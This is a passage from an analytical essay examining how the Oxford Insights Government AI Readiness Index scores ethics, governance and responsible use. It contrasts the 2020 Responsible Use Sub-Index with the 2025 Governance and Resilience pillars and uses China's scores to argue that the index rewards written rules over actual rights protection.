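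Oxford Insights could settle the matter by recalculating the 2024 ranking with the 2025 indicators and weights or, if older data are missing, with at least the indicators available in both years. The 2025 report does not include such a recalculation.

Iida and colleagues plan to refine their approach in 2026, and they invite governments to submit evidence about their work for that year's edition. This should reduce the number of policies that researchers miss. But a government that submits good evidence may rise in the ranking for work it had already done by 2025, and governments with few staff to prepare a submission may fall behind.

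## How ethics, governance and responsible use are scored

A government can be well prepared to use AI and still use it in ways that harm people. Oxford Insights covered this risk in a separate ranking in 2020 and in small parts of the main index up to 2024. The 2025 edition covers it in two pillars, Governance and Resilience.

### The Responsible Use Sub-Index of 2020

With the 2020 edition, Shearer and colleagues published a pilot ranking called the Responsible Use Sub-Index. It covered 34 countries, a fifth as many as the main index, and used nine indicators in four clusters: inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy. The clusters come from the OECD's 2019 AI principles. In those principles, transparency includes people knowing when they are dealing with an AI system and being able to challenge its results. Accountability means that the organisations behind a system answer for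 how it works. The OECD also calls for AI to be robust, secure and safe, but the sub-index had no cluster for this.

One of its sources appears to have been Freedom on the Net, a rating of internet freedom by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House rates the rights people enjoy in practice, so a privacy law earns a country little credit if the police ignore it. It considers the actions of technology companies as well as the state's. It accepts some restrictions, but expects censorship and surveillance to be minimal, transparent and open to appeal by those affected.

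Estonia, Norway, Finland and Sweden finished in the top five. The United States, first in the main index, came 24th, and India, Russia and China were near the bottom. Britain also did much worse than in the main index, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and US marked down on responsible AI*.

The United States ranked 1st among the 172 countries in the main index and 24th among the 34 in the responsible-use sub-index. A rank of 24th is in the bottom third of the sub-index but would be a good result in the main index. A low rank in the sub-index also does not imply a low rank worldwide, because the sub-index left out 138 of the countries in the main index. Still, the separate ranking let readers see that a country led on readiness but did poorly on responsible use, which a single average would have hidden.

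In the 2021 report, Oxford Insights promised a standalone edition of the sub-index for 2022, but it seems never to have published one. In the foreword to the 2022 index, by Rogerson and colleagues, Stirling promises interviews and case studies over the following year but doesn't mention a new ranking of responsible use. The 2022 and 2023 reports have no section on the sub-index either.

### Ethics and bias in the main index

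From 2020 to 2024, the Governance and Ethics dimension was the part of the main index most closely related to responsible use. Only one of its five indicators in 2022, the national ethics framework, was specific to AI. Data protection law, for example, covers personal information whether or not a government uses AI to analyse it.

The ethics framework had an implied weight of only 1.7% (1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5). As with the strategy indicator, a government could earn the points by publishing a good document, even if it then ignored it.

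Shearer and colleagues introduced Data Representativeness in 2020 as a proxy for the risk of bias against people who are rarely online. It made up a ninth of the total score, almost seven times as much as the ethics framework.

However, indicators of internet access can detect only bias that comes from people missing from the data. Bias can also come from past decisions. If a welfare agency has investigated one ethnic group more often than others, its records will contain more proven fraud by members of that group. A system trained on those records may keep singling the group out, even if everyone in the country is online.

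The proxy also had little to do with how a government treats its citizens. Cheaper phones would have raised China's score without any change in censorship or surveillance.

The 2025 framework has no dimension for representativeness. Its nearest equivalent is data quality, in the AI Infrastructure pillar. Iida and colleagues describe this as having enough good data that is accessible and moves securely within the country and across its borders, without mentioning whether the data represent the whole population.

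### What the 2025 pillars contain

Governance and Resilience together make up 25% of the 2025 total, three times the share that Governance and Ethics had in 2022 and 2023.

The Governance pillar has two dimensions, governance principles and regulatory compliance. The first covers whether a government has clear principles for developing and adopting AI while protecting people's rights, and whether it promotes them through its own practices and structures. Despite its name, regulatory compliance probably concerns the rules themselves more than whether companies and public agencies obey them. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported a score of 92.25% for the compliance of the country's legislation with international standards, which appears to be Ukraine's result on this dimension.

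Iida and colleagues do not list the indicators, but the scores give some idea of them. Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates all score 72.50 for Governance. Researchers probably worked through a checklist of laws, principles and institutions, and these countries earned the same number of points. Six countries would be unlikely to tie to the second decimal place if the pillar included a finely graded measure on which they differed, such as a rating of internet freedom out of 100. Less regular scores, such as China's 91.14, suggest that at least one indicator has a finer scale, but it did not separate these six. Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates have the same Governance score even though they differ greatly in how freely people can criticise the government.

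The regional chapters give further hints about the evidence, and the examples from Sub-Saharan Africa all concern documents. Iida and colleagues count 14 countries there with AI ethics principles under development, but only one, Namibia, with published guidelines. They also find that 13 countries commit in their AI strategies to monitoring risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Namibia's Governance score is 52.88, lower than those of more than a dozen other countries in the region, so published guidelines cannot add much to the score.

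The Governance pillar may give considerable credit for general laws that were not written for AI. This could explain why some countries score much higher for Governance than for Policy Capacity, which concerns their AI policy. Morocco scores 78.75 for Governance and 23 for Policy Capacity, while Slovakia scores 72.50 and 19.

Resilience also has two dimensions. Societal transition covers the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI use, and safety and security covers whether the government monitors and prepares for new risks. Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links public bodies that study the risks of advanced AI, seems to help a country's score. Kenya, the only member in Sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th in the world for Resilience and 68th overall. Iida and colleagues also mention safety institutes in explaining why the Pacific does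 better on this pillar than on others.

Resilience scores must reflect more than AI policy. Kiribati scores 0 for Policy Capacity but 41.58 for Resilience. That is higher than Malaysia (38.33) and Thailand (37.35), which both have far more developed AI policies. Either the pillar includes general social and economic conditions, or estimates for missing data have raised Kiribati's score.

### China in 2020 and 2025

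Iida and colleagues write that their measures capture whether the benefits of AI are achieved "while people's rights and freedoms are being upheld". China is a good test of this claim because it did so badly in the 2020 sub-index.

| Country | Responsible Use Sub-Index, 2020 (34 countries) | Governance, 2025 | Resilience, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Top five | 94.02 | 77.50 |
| Estonia | Top five | 90.00 | 64.38 |
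| Finland | Top five | 84.20 | 62.00 |
| Sweden | Top five | 81.52 | 61.17 |
| United States | 24th | 82.50 | 78.28 |
| India | Near the bottom | 64.03 | 59.46 |
| Russia | Near the bottom | 74.14 | 47.13 |
| China | Near the bottom | 91.14 | 77.34 |

India and Russia still have the lowest Governance scores in this group, but China has the second highest. China ranks 10th in the world on that pillar, and the United States ranks 27th. China also scores higher than 21 of the European Union's 27 members, all of which are subject to the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation. In Resilience, China scores at least 12 points higher than Estonia, Finland and Sweden.

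Part of the difference may come from real changes in Chinese law, since researchers who look for rules and principles will find many in China. China passed a general data protection law in 2021, and binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI took effect in 2022 and 2023. Iida and colleagues also mention China's updated framework for classifying AI risks and its Shanghai Declaration on global AI governance.

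China's generative AI rules require systems to uphold "core socialist values", which restricts what a chatbot may tell users about politics. The rules could earn China credit on a checklist of AI governance, even though this restriction would lower its rating for internet freedom.

The United States, by contrast, has fewer national rules. Iida and colleagues point to a state law, California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to be transparent and monitor risks, with fines of up to $1 million. They describe national policy as focused more on staying ahead of other countries than on ethical safeguards. This would explain a lower score on a checklist of rules, but it doesn't show that Americans have less protection from their government than Chinese citizens do.

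China's score of 91.14 in the Governance pillar also limits how much any measure of actual freedom can count there. If China scored 10 out of 100 on such a measure and full marks on everything else, the measure would have to make up less than a tenth of the pillar, or about 1.5% of the whole index. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, scores higher than China, at 93.21. Chile, a democracy, scores 53.54, slightly less than Cameroon.

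The Governance pillar almost certainly measures mainly written rules and institutions. The 2020 sub-index came closer to measuring how well people are actually protected, at least if it relied on sources like Freedom House. The two results for China are therefore compatible, because China has built an extensive system of AI regulation while its government still censors and monitors its citizens on a large scale. Another pillar might include a rights measure, but the published descriptions of the other five give no sign of one.

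This choice affects the overall ranking. If China had India's Governance score of 64.03, its total would fall by about 4 points, and it would rank 14th instead of 8th.

### The case for accepting different instruments

Iida and colleagues reasonably argue against judging all governments by the same policies. Some governments mainly want to promote AI, some mainly want to limit its risks, and others put more weight on involving the public. They also work within different political systems. The index therefore includes a range of policy instruments, economic measures and regulatory approaches.

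The firm seems to have largely followed this principle in its scoring. Japan relies mainly on guidance and scores 80.46 for Governance. South Korea, which passed a comprehensive AI law with heavy fines, scores 90.73, but El Salvador also has an AI law and scores only 49.75. Passing a law is evidently not enough for a high score, and a government can do fairly well with a lighter approach.

The argument is much weaker as a reason for leaving out results. Two instruments are equally good only if they protect people equally well, and checking that means looking at what happens to people. How well an instrument protects people also depends on the political system. A voluntary code may work where journalists can expose a ministry that breaks it and citizens can take the ministry to court, but even a strict law may do little to restrain a government that controls the press and the courts.

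The Global Index on Responsible AI, by contrast, compares 135 countries on five dimensions linked to human rights, including inclusion, labour, and trust and safety. The Global Center on AI Governance compiles it with a network of 135 regional experts. The index found a widening divide between countries with enforceable rules and those that rely mainly on non-binding principles and voluntary frameworks, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Iida and colleagues treat the two as alternative routes to the same goal, which makes that divide harder to see.

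The same index finds that governments are moving to regulate private companies' AI but often fail to disclose, monitor or oversee their own algorithmic systems. This is a serious gap for a ranking of governments, because a state can have detailed rules for companies but few checks on the systems it uses to police its citizens or decide who receives benefits.
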